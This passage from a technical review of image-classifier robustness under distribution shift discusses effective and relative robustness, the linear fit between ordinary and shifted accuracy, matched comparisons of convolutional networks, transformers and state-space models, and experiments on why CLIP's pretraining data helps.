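Effective robustness alone can reward a bad trade. If someone had produced A by applying an intervention to B, the intervention would have raised effective robustness by 14.1 points and still left the model recognising fewer shifted images. Taori and colleagues therefore add a plain before-and-after comparison, relative robustness. For a model f′ made by applying an intervention to f, it is

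τ(f′) = acc₂(f′) − acc₂(f)

In the example, τ = 75 − 76 = −1. They consider an intervention useful only if both ρ and τ are positive.

The change in effective robustness, ρ(f′) − ρ(f), equals τ minus the change in β. If an intervention doesn't change accuracy on ordinary photographs, β stays the same, so each point of accuracy gained under shift adds a point of effective robustness.

Newer papers do not all define "effective robustness" the same way. In *What Does Attention Transfer Transfer?*, Ponnock (2026) uses the term for shifted accuracy divided by ordinary accuracy, and warns that this conflicts with the original definition. The ratio is 0.94 for A and 0.84 for B, which ranks them in the same order as the original definition does. But the ratio tends to rise with ordinary accuracy alone. Under the halved-odds baseline, a standard model with 50% accuracy keeps 33.3% under shift, a ratio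 of 0.67, while one with 90% keeps 81.8%, a ratio of 0.91, and both have ρ = 0. When Ponnock trained small transformers to copy another network's attention patterns, the ratio rose with longer training, but the trend was negative under the original definition.

### A nearly perfect line on ImageNetV2

Accuracy on ordinary photographs predicted accuracy on most of the natural shifts very well. The r² of the fitted line, where 1 is a perfect fit, rounded to 1.00 for ImageNetV2. It was 0.95 for ObjectNet and for single frames of ImageNet-Vid-Robust, and 0.83 for single frames of YTBB-Robust. The YTBB classes match ImageNet's poorly, which probably explains the looser fit.

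Most interventions left a model on or very near the line for ImageNetV2 and ObjectNet. The table gives some of the ImageNetV2 results, with effective robustness in percentage points.

| Model | Accuracy on ImageNet | ρ on ImageNetV2 |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.1% | −0.77 |
| + Squeeze-and-Excitation | 77.6% | 0.08 |
| + AugMix | 77.5% | −0.53 |
| + DeepAugment | 76.7% | 0.73 |
| + DeepAugment and AugMix | 75.8% | −0.08 |
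| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 0.27 |
| ResNet-152, pretrained on 11,000 ImageNet classes | 76.2% | 2.09 |
| ResNet-101, pretrained on JFT-300M | 79.2% | −0.23 |
| ResNeXt-101 | 79.3% | −0.34 |
| ResNeXt-101, pretrained on Instagram | 82.7% | 1.59 |
| EfficientNet-L2, trained with JFT-300M | 88.3% | 1.11 |

Small differences in the last column mean little. The testbed contains four ordinary ResNet-50s, trained with different code and no robustness method, and their effective robustness ranges from −0.77 to 0.31. DeepAugment on its own is just outside that range.

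Training on more data is the main exception, but it does not help consistently. The Instagram networks gained about 1.5 points, while a ResNet-101 pretrained on 300 million JFT images gained nothing. The network with the highest score in the table leads the plain ResNet-152 by 1.8 points in effective robustness, but its accuracy on ordinary photographs is 2.1 points lower, so it is unlikely to recognise more of the ImageNetV2 images. Even the best gains are modest. The EfficientNet's accuracy dropped by 7.5 points on ImageNetV2, instead of the expected 8.6.

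To test whether quantity alone explained the exception, Taori and colleagues trained networks on subsets of ImageNet-1K, ranging from a half to a thirty-second of its images, and on 500, 250 or 125 of its classes. Less data lowered accuracy on both test sets, but the networks stayed on the line. The experiment used no more than 1.28 million images, so it doesn't rule out a benefit from quantity at a much larger scale. It does suggest that, at this scale, adding more photographs of the same kind isn't enough to raise networks above the line.

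Results on the video tests were less uniform. On single frames from YTBB-Robust, a ResNet-50 trained on JPEG-compressed images had an effective robustness of 5.4 points and a relative robustness of 6.3, so a simple synthetic augmentation helped. Both measures are necessary, as adversarial training showed on the stricter tests with neighbouring frames. On ImageNet-Vid-Robust, adversarially trained ResNet-50s averaged 4.3 points of effective robustness but −8.5 points of relative robustness. Although their predictions changed less from frame to frame than their low accuracy would suggest, they were still wrong more often than a plain ResNet-50.

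The relationship between ImageNet and ImageNet-A accuracy bends at ResNet-50's accuracy, because ImageNet-A was built from images that a ResNet-50 got wrong. Models less accurate than ResNet-50 scored close to the 0.5% expected from guessing. Among more accurate models, each extra percentage point on ImageNet brought at least eight on ImageNet-A. Taori and colleagues fit the two halves separately and then found that robustness interventions had little effect.

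Synthetic tests did not reliably predict robustness to natural shifts. Among the non-standard models, effective robustness on ImageNetV2 correlated only weakly with robustness to corruptions (r = 0.24) and not at all with robustness to adversarial attacks (r = −0.05). The correlation with corruptions was higher on single video frames (r = 0.61 and 0.52), but no individual corruption predicted robustness to every natural shift.

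### The exchange over renditions

Hendrycks and colleagues argued mainly against the 2019 manuscript that preceded this paper, offering results on ImageNet-R as proof that synthetic augmentation can help with a natural shift. Taori and colleagues replied in 2020 by adding ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch and the DeepAugment networks to their testbed. The DeepAugment networks were trained on images distorted by neural networks whose weights had been altered.

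Renditions and sketches gave similar pictures. Standard models again formed a trend, but interventions moved models much further from it than on ImageNetV2.

| Model | ρ on ImageNet-R |
|---|---|
| Best model trained on extra data | 29.1 |
| Adversarial training with feature denoising | 22.7 |
| ResNeXt-101 with DeepAugment and AugMix | 11.2 |
| ResNet-50 with DeepAugment and AugMix | 10.2 |
| EfficientNet with AdvProp | 7.5 |

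The ResNet-50 result is close to the 10.7-point gain that Hendrycks and colleagues had measured. Nearly all of that gain had to be effective robustness, because accuracy on ordinary photographs barely changed.

Adversarial training looks much better here than it did in the ResNet-50 comparison, where it raised the error on renditions by 4.7 points. The network with feature denoising, which adds layers to clean up its internal features, had high effective robustness and a relative robustness of 5.7 points. AdvProp, which mixes adversarial and ordinary images in training but normalises them separately, reached 57.8% on ImageNet-R, the highest accuracy of any model without extra data, compared with 52.1% for ResNeXt-101 with DeepAugment and AugMix. AdvProp's effective robustness is lower because it started from EfficientNet, a more accurate network. Taori and colleagues note that nobody had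 tried AdvProp on a ResNeXt, so the comparison doesn't show which method is better.

Evidence from both sides of this exchange contradicts the strong claim that gains from synthetic methods never carry over to natural shifts. Taori and colleagues had by then weakened their claim to "often little to no transfer", which allows an exception for renditions. Real Blurry Images, which they didn't add to their testbed, is another exception. DeepAugment with AugMix improves ResNet-50 by 7 points there, and any reasonable baseline would count most of that gain as effective robustness.

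Hendrycks and colleagues overstate their results when they call them a "resounding validation" of synthetic benchmarks. Excluding some adversarially trained models with low accuracy, the two networks trained with DeepAugment and AugMix had the highest effective robustness to ImageNet-C corruptions in the testbed, at 14.2 and 13.2 points. The same networks gained nothing on ImageNetV2 or ObjectNet. Choosing a model by its ImageNet-C score would therefore have helped with paintings and blur, but not with new photographs of ordinary objects.

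The correlations are similarly mixed. Robustness to corruptions correlated with effective robustness on ImageNet-R at only r = 0.35 overall, but at r = 0.76 among interventions other than adversarial training. The higher correlation supports using ImageNet-C to screen augmentation methods meant for renditions. It warrants some caution, because Taori and colleagues chose this group after noticing a trend in the plot, and about a dozen of its models are ResNet-50s that differ only in which corruption they were trained on.

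Hendrycks and colleagues also plot ImageNet accuracy against ImageNet-C accuracy to argue, contrary to the earlier manuscript, that the two are not coupled. This does not rebut Taori and colleagues, who found that many interventions give substantial effective robustness to corruptions and whose doubts were about natural shifts.

The testbed confirmed that pretraining on ImageNet-21K helped very little on renditions, while pretraining on Instagram images helped a great deal. Hendrycks and colleagues had set the Instagram result aside because Instagram contains renditions. Taori and colleagues kept it and asked the dataset's creators how common renditions were. They say that until this is known, the result could show how much a model gains from social media images with many renditions or with almost none.

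Results in the appendix of Taori and colleagues' paper seem to conflict with their claim that more diverse data was the only intervention to help on several natural shifts. DeepAugment gave effective robustness on ImageNet-R and on the single frames of both video sets, where it did about as well as training on several corruptions at once. Extra data is still the only approach in the testbed that helped with both renditions and ImageNetV2.

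### Where the line holds and where it fails

Effective robustness makes sense only if standard models really do follow a predictable trend. Theory gives no reason to expect one. The usual guarantees have the form

|acc_D(f) − acc_D′(f)| ≤ d(D, D′)

where D and D′ are the two kinds of data and d is a measure of how far apart they are. If d is 0.3, a model with 90% accuracy on D could have anything from 60% to 100% on D′, and two equally accurate models could end up at opposite ends.

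In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) used more than 3,000 trained models to test how general the trend is. They applied the probit transform, which is similar to the logit, and fitted a line for each shift.

| Trained on | Tested on | R² of the line |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.2, a new set collected in the same way | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10 | CINIC-10, built from ImageNet pictures | 0.991 |
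| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 with simulated fog | 0.990 |
| ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | 0.996 |
| Satellite images, 2002–2013 | Satellite images, 2016–2018, worst region | 0.984 |
| Camera traps, with ImageNet pretraining | New camera traps | 0.881 |
| Camera traps, without pretraining | New camera traps | 0.536 |

The same line often fitted very different methods. On CIFAR-10.2, older methods such as nearest neighbours, which labels an image by finding similar training images, fell on the same line as modern neural networks. Changing a model's size or settings, stopping its training early, or using as little as 1% of the training images only moved it along the line.

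The trend did not hold on tissue images from a hospital outside the training data. Models with 95% accuracy on the familiar hospitals scored anywhere from about 50%, which is chance in this two-class task, to 95% on the new one. Averaging ten training runs of each model didn't remove the spread, and strong data augmentation only narrowed it. ImageNet pretraining didn't make the two accuracies more closely related. The fit was also poor for some corruptions of CIFAR-10, especially random noise, and for a version of the camera-trap data with a different in-distribution test set. Effective robustness has no clear meaning in these cases because there is no reliable β to subtract.

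Models pretrained on ImageNet followed the same line as the others on CIFAR-10 and the satellite images, but a separate one on the camera traps. Miller and colleagues partially explain why a line fits some shifts well and others badly, using a simplified setting where the data form bell-shaped clusters. In that setting, the fit depends on how the shift changes the spread of the data in different directions, which correctly predicts a poor fit for random noise.

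In-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy can even be negatively correlated. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) showed that noisy training data combined with irrelevant "nuisance" features can be enough to cause this. Plausibly, a model that fits the noise closely does so by using features that become harmful when the data change. If so, the model with the best in-distribution accuracy would be a poor choice for the shifted data.

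The table includes no shifts to sketches or renditions. The evidence of a linear trend for those shifts comes from the appendix by Taori and colleagues, where the best interventions are 10 to 30 points away from the line. Ordinary accuracy, which predicts accuracy on ImageNetV2 well, is therefore a much weaker guide to accuracy on paintings.

### The problem of different training sets

Effective robustness also assumes that the ordinary test set resembles every model's training data equally closely. That was nearly true when everyone trained on ImageNet, but it isn't true for CLIP models, which learn from captioned web images and may never train on ImageNet.

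An invented example shows the problem, again using a baseline that halves the odds. An ImageNet model and a web-trained model both recognise 60% of a set of shifted images. The ImageNet model is 75% accurate on ImageNet. Halving its odds of 3 to 1 gives 1.5 to 1, or a baseline of 60%, so its effective robustness is zero. The web-trained model is only 70% accurate on ImageNet because it was trained on different images. Its baseline is therefore 53.8%, and its effective robustness is 6.2 points. It scores higher only because its lower accuracy on ImageNet lowers its baseline.

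Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023) demonstrated the effect with real models in *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*. They compared 36 models trained on ImageNet with 13 CLIP models trained on YFCC-15M, a set of 15 million captioned images, using ImageNetV2 as the shifted test. With ImageNet as the ordinary test set, the YFCC models were mostly above the ImageNet models' line and so looked more robust. They then made a second ordinary test set from YFCC images, which they labelled automatically by matching captions to ImageNet's class names. When they used this test set in place of ImageNet, the ImageNet models looked more robust.

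Their remedy is to predict shifted accuracy from both ordinary accuracies at once:

logit(β(x, y)) = w₁ · logit(x) + w₂ · logit(y) + b

Here x and y are a model's accuracies on the two ordinary test sets, so the line becomes a plane. Effective robustness is still the actual accuracy on the shifted data minus β. In a test with 148 models trained on CIFAR-10, on ImageNet or on a mixture of the two, the average error in predicting accuracy on CIFAR-10.2 fell from 2.22 points to 0.95. The apparent effective robustness of the ImageNet models fell from 3.91 points to 0.56. Shi and colleagues report that the advantage of CLIP-type models also shrinks under the new measure.

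The new measure has its own weakness. Taori and colleagues fit their baseline only to standard models and then judge the others against it, whereas Shi and colleagues fit the plane to models from all the training sets they are comparing. Together, the two ordinary accuracies largely reveal which data a model was trained on. If web images do make models more robust, the plane's prediction can therefore include some of that benefit, and the measure will miss that part. A near-zero score means that the two ordinary accuracies predict the shifted one, but the training data may still have made a difference.

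This objection to single-reference scores applies less to the 29.1 points on ImageNet-R than to scores for CLIP, because the Instagram networks finished their training on ImageNet-1K.

### What correlation across models cannot establish

Even a strong correlation between two tests doesn't mean that training for one will help with the other. Gu and colleagues had earlier found that accuracy on images with altered brightness, hue or saturation correlated at about 0.95 with robustness across video frames. The testbed includes a ResNet-50 trained on altered saturation. It loses only 1 point of accuracy when saturation is altered, compared with 12 for an ordinary network, but it loses 18 points on the video test, where the ordinary network loses 19. Taori and colleagues think general accuracy explains much of the original correlation, since a more accurate network does better on both tests.

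Correlation across existing models also can't separate the effects of changes that occur together. A network pretrained on Instagram differs from one without that pretraining in the number of images, their subjects and styles, their labels, and the length of training, so its effective robustness can only be attributed to all of these differences combined. The 204 models also aren't independent pieces of evidence, because many are variants of a few designs, especially ResNet-50. A line fitted to them predicts the results of similar models well, but is much less informative about new kinds of models or training.

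Djolonga, Yung and colleagues, in *On Robustness and Transferability of Convolutional Neural Networks*, combined a survey with an experiment that avoids part of this problem. They surveyed 39 models on 23 robustness measures and found that, as in the larger testbed, all the measures ranked the models in a similar order and most added little information beyond ImageNet accuracy. For the experiment, they pretrained the same network, a wide ResNet-101, on 1, 5 or 13 million images from ImageNet-21K for three different lengths of time, then trained each version on ImageNet-1K and tested it. The table shows the reduction in error relative to the version with the fewest images and the shortest training. For example, a fall from 40% to 30% would be a 25% reduction.

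| Pretraining images | Training steps | ImageNetV2 | ObjectNet | ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 112,000 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 1 million | 1.12 million | −4.9% | −3.7% | 0.2% |
| 13 million | 112,000 | 25.7% | 16.7% | 25.9% |
| 13 million | 1.12 million | 32.3% | 25.4% | 38.7% |

Longer training helped with 13 million training images, but was useless or slightly harmful with a million. The benefit of a larger model also depended on the amount of data. After the longest training, replacing a ResNet-50 with the wide ResNet-101 cut the error on ImageNetV2 by 18.0% with 13 million images, but made no difference with a million. An observational comparison of model size alone would average over these cases and miss the interaction between size and data.

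Djolonga and colleagues report total error, without subtracting what ordinary accuracy predicts, so their results are compatible with the finding that ImageNet-21K pretraining adds no effective robustness. The five models in the larger testbed with a similar kind of ImageNet-21K pretraining were very accurate, and their effective robustness on ImageNetV2 was between −1.35 and −0.31. More data of this kind can therefore make a model much better on shifted photographs while its accuracy on them stays at or just below what its ordinary accuracy predicts. For someone choosing a model to use, the lower error matters more. Djolonga and colleagues did not test on sketches or renditions, so their experiment can't show whether 13 million photographs would have helped there.

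To find out what pretraining on more images changes, Djolonga and colleagues pasted 614 objects onto 867 plain backgrounds at different sizes, positions and angles. The extra pretraining images made accuracy more even across all three, especially for the larger network, with the biggest improvement on small objects. They also found that enlarging the test images often raised accuracy on ObjectNet and ImageNet-A substantially, with no change to the training data. Published models take images of different sizes, so some of the differences between them in a survey may come from image size rather than training.

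## Matched comparisons of convolutional networks and transformers

Hendrycks and colleagues found in 2020 that self-attention did little for accuracy on renditions, but they tested only small modules such as the one that *CBAM* (2018) inserted into ResNets and similar networks. Their finding therefore doesn't apply to vision transformers, which use self-attention as their main operation.

A vision transformer (ViT) cuts an image into square patches, usually 16 by 16 pixels, so a 224-by-224 image gives 196 patches. It turns each patch into a list of numbers and adds a code for the patch's position. Each self-attention layer then updates every patch with a weighted average over all the patches:

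zᵢ = Σⱼ aᵢⱼ vⱼ, where aᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ·kⱼ / √d) / Σₘ exp(qᵢ·kₘ / √d)

Here d is the length of q, and the network computes q, k and v from each patch's current numbers, so the weights aᵢⱼ depend on the image. Opposite corners of the image can affect each other from the first layer. A convolution uses small, fixed filters, which build in the assumptions that nearby pixels belong together and that an object looks the same wherever it appears. *Foundations and Models in Modern Computer Vision* (2025) notes that transformers have weaker built-in assumptions and typically need a lot of data to perform well.

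### Why early comparisons were unfair

Early studies favoured transformers. Paul and Chen (2021), in *Vision Transformers are Robust Learners*, concluded that ViT significantly outperformed two kinds of ResNet on six ImageNet test sets. Bhojanapalli, Chakrabarti and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Robustness of Transformers for Image Classification*, concluded more cautiously that ViTs are at least as robust as ResNets when pretrained on enough data.

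In *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?*, Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021) objected that such comparisons changed several things at once. A typical one compared a ResNet-50, which has 25 million parameters (learned settings), with a ViT-B, which has 86 million. The networks also differed in training data, number of epochs and augmentation, any of which could explain the transformer's lead.

They instead compared ResNet-50 with DeiT-S, a transformer with 22 million parameters. They trained both models for 100 epochs on ImageNet-1K alone, and the two reached almost the same accuracy on ordinary photographs. DeiT-S's recipe includes a different optimizer (the rule for adjusting parameters) from ResNet-50's and three augmentations: RandAugment applies random simple edits, MixUp blends two images, and CutMix pastes part of one image into another. They also searched for the best recipe for ResNet-50,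 and found that it did best with its usual optimizer plus RandAugment and MixUp.

| Network and training | ImageNet accuracy | ImageNet-A accuracy | ImageNet-C mCE | Stylized-ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, usual recipe | 76.9% | 3.2% | 57.9% | 8.3% |
| ResNet-50, DeiT-S's recipe | 76.3% | 4.5% | 55.6% | 8.2% |
| ResNet-50, best recipe found | 75.7% | 6.3% | 52.3% | 10.8% |
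| ResNet-50, trained to imitate DeiT-S | 76.7% | 5.2% | 54.2% | 9.8% |
| DeiT-S | 76.8% | 12.2% | 48.0% | 13.0% |

Bai and colleagues conclude that DeiT-S's lead comes mainly from its self-attention-like architecture and that the training recipe has only subtle effects. Judging by their results, the recipe seems to matter more than that. The best recipe closed more than half of the gap between ResNet-50 and DeiT-S on ImageNet-C and on Stylized-ImageNet, which consists of repainted photographs, and a third of the gap on ImageNet-A. ImageNet-A is also a poor test for this pair because it has a built-in bias against ResNet-50.

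The imitation experiment is better evidence for their view. A ResNet-50 trained to reproduce DeiT-S's class probabilities still performed much worse than DeiT-S, whereas a DeiT-S trained to imitate a ResNet-50 scored 10.9% on ImageNet-A, far above its teacher's 4.5%. The gap also persisted with 300 epochs of training, but it was smaller when DeiT-S was compared with a larger network. ResNet-101, which has twice the parameters of DeiT-S and about the same ordinary accuracy, scored 17.6% on ImageNet-A, compared with 19.2% for DeiT-S.

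### Convolutional networks with parts borrowed from transformers

Two of the same researchers, Yutong Bai and Cihang Xie, soon helped overturn the conclusion about self-attention. In *Can CNNs Be More Robust Than Transformers?*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2022) gave ResNets and DeiT-S the same 300-epoch training recipe and a similar amount of computation. They also tested on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch, which the 2021 study had not used.

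They started from four modernised ResNets with depthwise convolutions, which filter each feature separately and so leave enough computation for a wider network. They then made three changes:

- They replaced the overlapping filters at the start of the network with separate 16-by-16 patches, as in a ViT.
- They enlarged the later filters from 3 by 3 to 11 by 11 (7 by 7 in one network), to imitate the long reach of self-attention.
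- They cut the normalization layers, which rescale the features, and the activation layers, which apply a simple nonlinear function, from three of each per block to one.

The table shows two of the four networks, which differ in the layout of their blocks.

| Network | ImageNet | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 78.4% | 39.2% | 27.7% |
| DeiT-S | 79.8% | 41.9% | 29.1% |
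| ResNet-DW | 79.7% | 41.3% | 29.1% |
| + patches | 78.5% | 44.8% | 32.0% |
| + all three changes | 79.4% | 45.9% | 33.0% |
| ResNet-Up-Inverted-DW | 79.7% | 42.9% | 30.8% |
| + large filters and fewer layers | 81.4% | 48.3% | 33.8% |
| + all three changes | 79.2% | 48.7% | 35.2% |

With all three changes, the four convolutional networks beat DeiT-S by 4.0 to 6.8 points on renditions and 3.7 to 6.1 on sketches. Chance can't explain these leads, since scores from three training runs had standard deviations of at most 0.3 points. The leads may be slightly inflated, because Wang, Bai and colleagues chose the filter sizes and the layers to keep by comparing scores on the same test sets, and DeiT-S had no such tuning.

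Before any of the three changes, ResNet-DW already matched DeiT-S on sketches and came within a point of it on renditions, while ResNet-Up-Inverted-DW beat it on both. DeiT-S's clear lead was on ImageNet-C and Stylized-ImageNet. Adding patches to the other two changes raised ResNet-Up-Inverted-DW's score by 0.4 points on renditions and 1.4 on sketches but lowered it by 2.2 on ordinary photographs.

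Larger networks gave a similar result. An ordinary ResNet-200 scored 45.1% on ImageNet-R and 34.5% on ImageNet-Sketch, while DeiT-B scored 44.7% and 32.0%. The two models had almost identical accuracy on ordinary photographs.

The exception was ImageNet-A, where DeiT-S recognised 19.9% of the images and the redesigned networks only 12% to 14%. Enlarging the test images to 320 pixels narrowed the gap, perhaps because objects in ImageNet-A tend to be small. At that size, DeiT-S recognised 23.6% and the redesigned networks 19% to 22%. The choice of test sets therefore explains part of the disagreement between the 2021 and 2022 studies.

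### Giving each design its own best training

Pinto, Torr and Dokania (2022), in *An Impartial Take to the CNN vs Transformer Robustness Contest*, criticised the 2021 study on different grounds. The study had cut DeiT-S's training from 300 epochs to 100 and dropped some of its usual regularisation, which made the training recipes more alike but weakened the transformer. Pinto et al. also regard parameter counts as a poor way to match networks. For example, two ViT-L models have about 305 million parameters each, but the one with smaller patches uses four times as much computation.

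They therefore took published networks with their standard training recipes, all pretrained on ImageNet-21K and then trained on ImageNet-1K. ConvNeXt is a convolutional network that borrows many transformer design choices but has no self-attention. Swin is a transformer that restricts attention to small windows, which shift between layers.

| Network | Parameters | ImageNet | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch |
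|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-B | 88 million | 85.5% | 62.5% | 48.6% |
| Swin-B | 87 million | 84.7% | 59.6% | 45.1% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 196 million | 86.3% | 64.6% | 50.1% |
| Swin-L | 195 million | 85.8% | 64.2% | 48.9% |
| ViT-L/16 | 304 million | 84.4% | 61.5% | 46.0% |

Pinto and colleagues found no clear winner, but they also compared other abilities, such as giving accurate confidence estimates. On renditions and sketches, ConvNeXt beat Swin at both sizes, though by only 0.3 points for the large networks on ImageNet-R. The study's design can't separate the effects of architecture and training recipe, so it is more useful for choosing a network than for explaining why one does better.

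Preprocessing can matter as much as architecture in such comparisons. Changing it raised a BiT ResNet-50's score from 74.0% to 80.1% on ordinary photographs and from 11.0% to 26.9% on ImageNet-A, but lowered its score on ImageNet-R by less than a point.

### New evidence from 2025 and 2026

*Contour Integration Underlies Human-Like Vision* (2025) compares convolutional networks and transformers on pictures of objects broken into fragments, using only networks trained on ImageNet-1K. The convolutional networks averaged 32.5% and the transformers 31.2%, a difference that was not statistically significant.

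By 2026 the comparison had extended to state-space models, which process patches in sequence and keep a running memory h:

hₜ = A hₜ₋₁ + B xₜ, yₜ = C hₜ + D xₜ

Here xₜ is the current patch, yₜ is the output, and A sets how fast the memory fades. Mamba, a popular version, adjusts B and C to the input. VMamba applies it to images by scanning the patches along four paths, so each patch receives information from every direction.

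In *CLIMP*, Shabtay, Zimerman and colleagues (2026) built a CLIP-type model from a VMamba image encoder and a Mamba text encoder. They compared it with models that paired transformer image encoders of the same size with the language model LLaMA. They started all the image encoders from ImageNet-1K weights, then trained every model for 10 epochs on CC12M, which has about 12 million captioned web images.

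| Image encoder | Text encoder | ImageNet-R, top-1 / top-5 | ImageNet-Sketch, top-1 / top-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT | LLaMA | 42.9% / 69.7% | 21.7% / 46.1% |
| FlexViT | LLaMA | 45.4% / 74.3% | 24.6% / 50.0% |
| RoPE-ViT | LLaMA | 47.8% / 76.0% | 27.4% / 53.1% |
| VMamba | Mamba-2 | 46.6% / 74.5% | 27.0% / 54.2% |

RoPE-ViT, a transformer that encodes patch positions differently, scored highest on ImageNet-R. Shabtay and colleagues report that CLIMP leads on ImageNet-Sketch, though the Mamba-2 version leads only in top-5 accuracy. CLIMP also has the best average over five test sets. For the Mamba-2 version, that lead comes almost entirely from ImageNet-O, a set made to test whether networks detect unfamiliar objects. On the other four sets, the Mamba-2 version and RoPE-ViT both average about 31.5%.

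The text encoder is another confound. Averaged over 28 classification datasets, RoPE-ViT beat VMamba by 1.1 points when both used LLaMA as the text encoder and by 0.5 with Mamba-2, but VMamba won by 1.5 with Mamba-1. The results therefore don't establish a general advantage for state-space image encoders.

Ponnock asked more narrowly whether a transformer's attention pattern, the table of weights aᵢⱼ, makes it robust, using small ViTs and 100 ImageNet classes. A teacher network first learned to reconstruct hidden parts of images. Some student networks then started from the teacher's weights, while others started from random weights and learned to copy only its attention patterns. A third group trained from scratch.

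The students that copied attention did so almost perfectly, but at first they looked less robust than those that inherited weights. Their ratio of shifted to ordinary accuracy, averaged over four shifted test sets, was lower by 0.058, 0.032 and 0.018 in three pairs of runs. A rule that stops training when ordinary accuracy levels off had cut their training short. After the full 300 epochs, the differences shrank to 0.004, 0.001 and 0.011. Comparing architectures after a fixed, short period of training could mislead in the same way.

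| Student | Ratio on ImageNet-R | Ratio on ImageNet-Sketch |
|---|---|---|
| Trained from scratch | 0.39 | 0.31 |
| Started from the teacher's weights | 0.49 | 0.44 |
| Copied attention, full training | 0.50 | 0.44 |

Ponnock argues that robustness probably depends on the features a network learns and not on its visible attention pattern. Forcing different patches to attend to more varied places had no detectable effect, which supports this view, though with three runs per setting an effect of a few points could have been missed. But in the table, students that copied only the attention did far better than students trained from scratch. Good attention patterns may therefore help a network learn robust features, even if varying one property of those patterns later makes no difference. The ImageNet-R figures cover only 19 classes.

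### Architecture beside data and augmentation

The next table compares these effects with the largest gains from augmentation and pretraining. The studies used different recipes and baselines, so only large differences between rows are meaningful.

| Change | Gain on ImageNet-R | Gain on ImageNet-Sketch |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 to DeiT-S, same recipe | 2.7 points | 1.4 points |
| ResNet-50 to the best redesigned convolutional network, same recipe | 9.5 | 7.5 |
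| Swin-B to ConvNeXt-B, own recipes | 2.8 | 3.6 |
| ViT to RoPE-ViT, both trained on captions | 4.9 | 5.7 |
| DeepAugment and AugMix added to ResNet-50 | 10.7 | not reported |
| Instagram pretraining added to ResNeXt-101 | 33.3 | not reported |

Replacing a ResNet with a transformer has a small effect when both are trained the same way. ResNet-50 scored 36.1% on ImageNet-R in the 2020 experiments and 39.2% with the DeiT recipe, so changing the recipe raised accuracy about as much as switching to DeiT-S did. DeiT-S leads the older ResNet-50 by 5.8 points, and someone comparing only those two results might credit the whole lead to self-attention.

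Other changes to the architecture can matter much more. Redesigning the convolutional network without adding self-attention improved performance on renditions nearly as much as the best augmentation had. Wang, Bai and colleagues didn't train their redesigned networks with DeepAugment or AugMix, so it is unknown whether the two gains would add up. Both are much smaller than the gain from training on Instagram images, which may have included many renditions.

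## Retraining on controlled data to see why pretraining helps

In the 2020 experiments, pretraining on ImageNet-21K barely reduced the error on ImageNet-R, while pretraining on Instagram images more than halved it. Hendrycks and colleagues had no access to the Instagram images, so they couldn't change the training data and retrain the network to find out why. A year later, CLIP showed an even larger gain in robustness, also unexplained, but this time other groups could experiment with public web images.

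### CLIP against a network of equal ImageNet accuracy

Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained CLIP on 400 million captioned images from the web. CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder, which turn images and text into lists of numbers called embeddings. Given an image, the model is trained to pick its real caption from 32,768 candidates, according to *CLIP*, OpenAI's announcement of the model. A contrastive loss trains the encoders to place the embeddings of an image and its own caption close together and those of other pairs far apart.

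To classify a picture, the user writes a short caption for each class, such as "a photo of a dog", and CLIP picks the caption whose embedding is closest to the picture's. This is called zero-shot classification because the model uses none of ImageNet's labelled training photographs.

The best CLIP model happened to have the same ImageNet accuracy as an ordinary ResNet-101, which makes their scores under shift easy to compare.

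| Test set | ResNet-101 | Zero-shot CLIP | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.2% | 76.2% | 0 |
| ImageNetV2 | 64.3% | 70.1% | 5.8 |
| ObjectNet | 32.6% | 72.3% | 39.7 |
| ImageNet-A | 2.7% | 77.1% | 74.4 |
| ImageNet-R | 37.7% | 88.9% | 51.2 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 25.2% | 60.2% | 35.0 |

The gain on ImageNet-R is almost five times what DeepAugment and AugMix together had achieved on a ResNet-50. The lead on ImageNet-A is partly due to that dataset's built-in bias against ResNet-50 and similar networks.

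Radford and colleagues then adapted CLIP to ImageNet by keeping its image encoder fixed and training a simple classifier on the embeddings of the ImageNet training photographs. Accuracy rose by 9.2 points to 85.4% on ImageNet and by 5.8 points on ImageNetV2, but it fell by 4.7 points on ImageNet-R, 3.8 on ObjectNet and 2.8 on ImageNet-Sketch. The field had taken about three years to make a gain of that size on ImageNet, yet average accuracy over seven shifted test sets did not improve. Classifiers trained on only a few photographs per class were more robust than the one trained on all of them, but less robust than zero-shot CLIP.

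Radford and colleagues warned against concluding that training on ImageNet makes networks fragile, because CLIP also differed from earlier networks in the size and diversity of its data and in its use of captions. The adapted model's results support their caution, since it still recognised about 84% of the renditions, more than twice as many as the ResNet-101. Most of CLIP's advantage on renditions must therefore come from the image encoder.

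### Captions, loss or images

In *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) tested five possible causes of CLIP's robustness: the number of training images, the kind of images, the captions used in training, the text prompts used in classification, and the contrastive loss.

To isolate the effect of the captions, Fang and colleagues needed images with both captions and class labels. Many ImageNet photographs came from Flickr, where the people who posted them had written titles, descriptions and tags. Fang and colleagues recovered this text for 463,622 of the training photographs to make ImageNet-Captions. For 94% of these, the text contains the name of the class. They could then train the same ResNet-50 on the same photographs twice, once with captions and a contrastive loss and once with ordinary labels.

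| Training on ImageNet-Captions | ImageNet | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels, 30% of the photographs | 29.3% | 10.8% | 3.6% |
| Captions, all the photographs | 31.5% | 10.9% | 2.7% |
| Labels, 40% of the photographs | 33.8% | 13.0% | 4.7% |
| Labels, all the photographs | 48.7% | 21.6% | 10.8% |
| "A photo of a …" as the caption, all the photographs | 50.5% | 17.4% | 7.5% |

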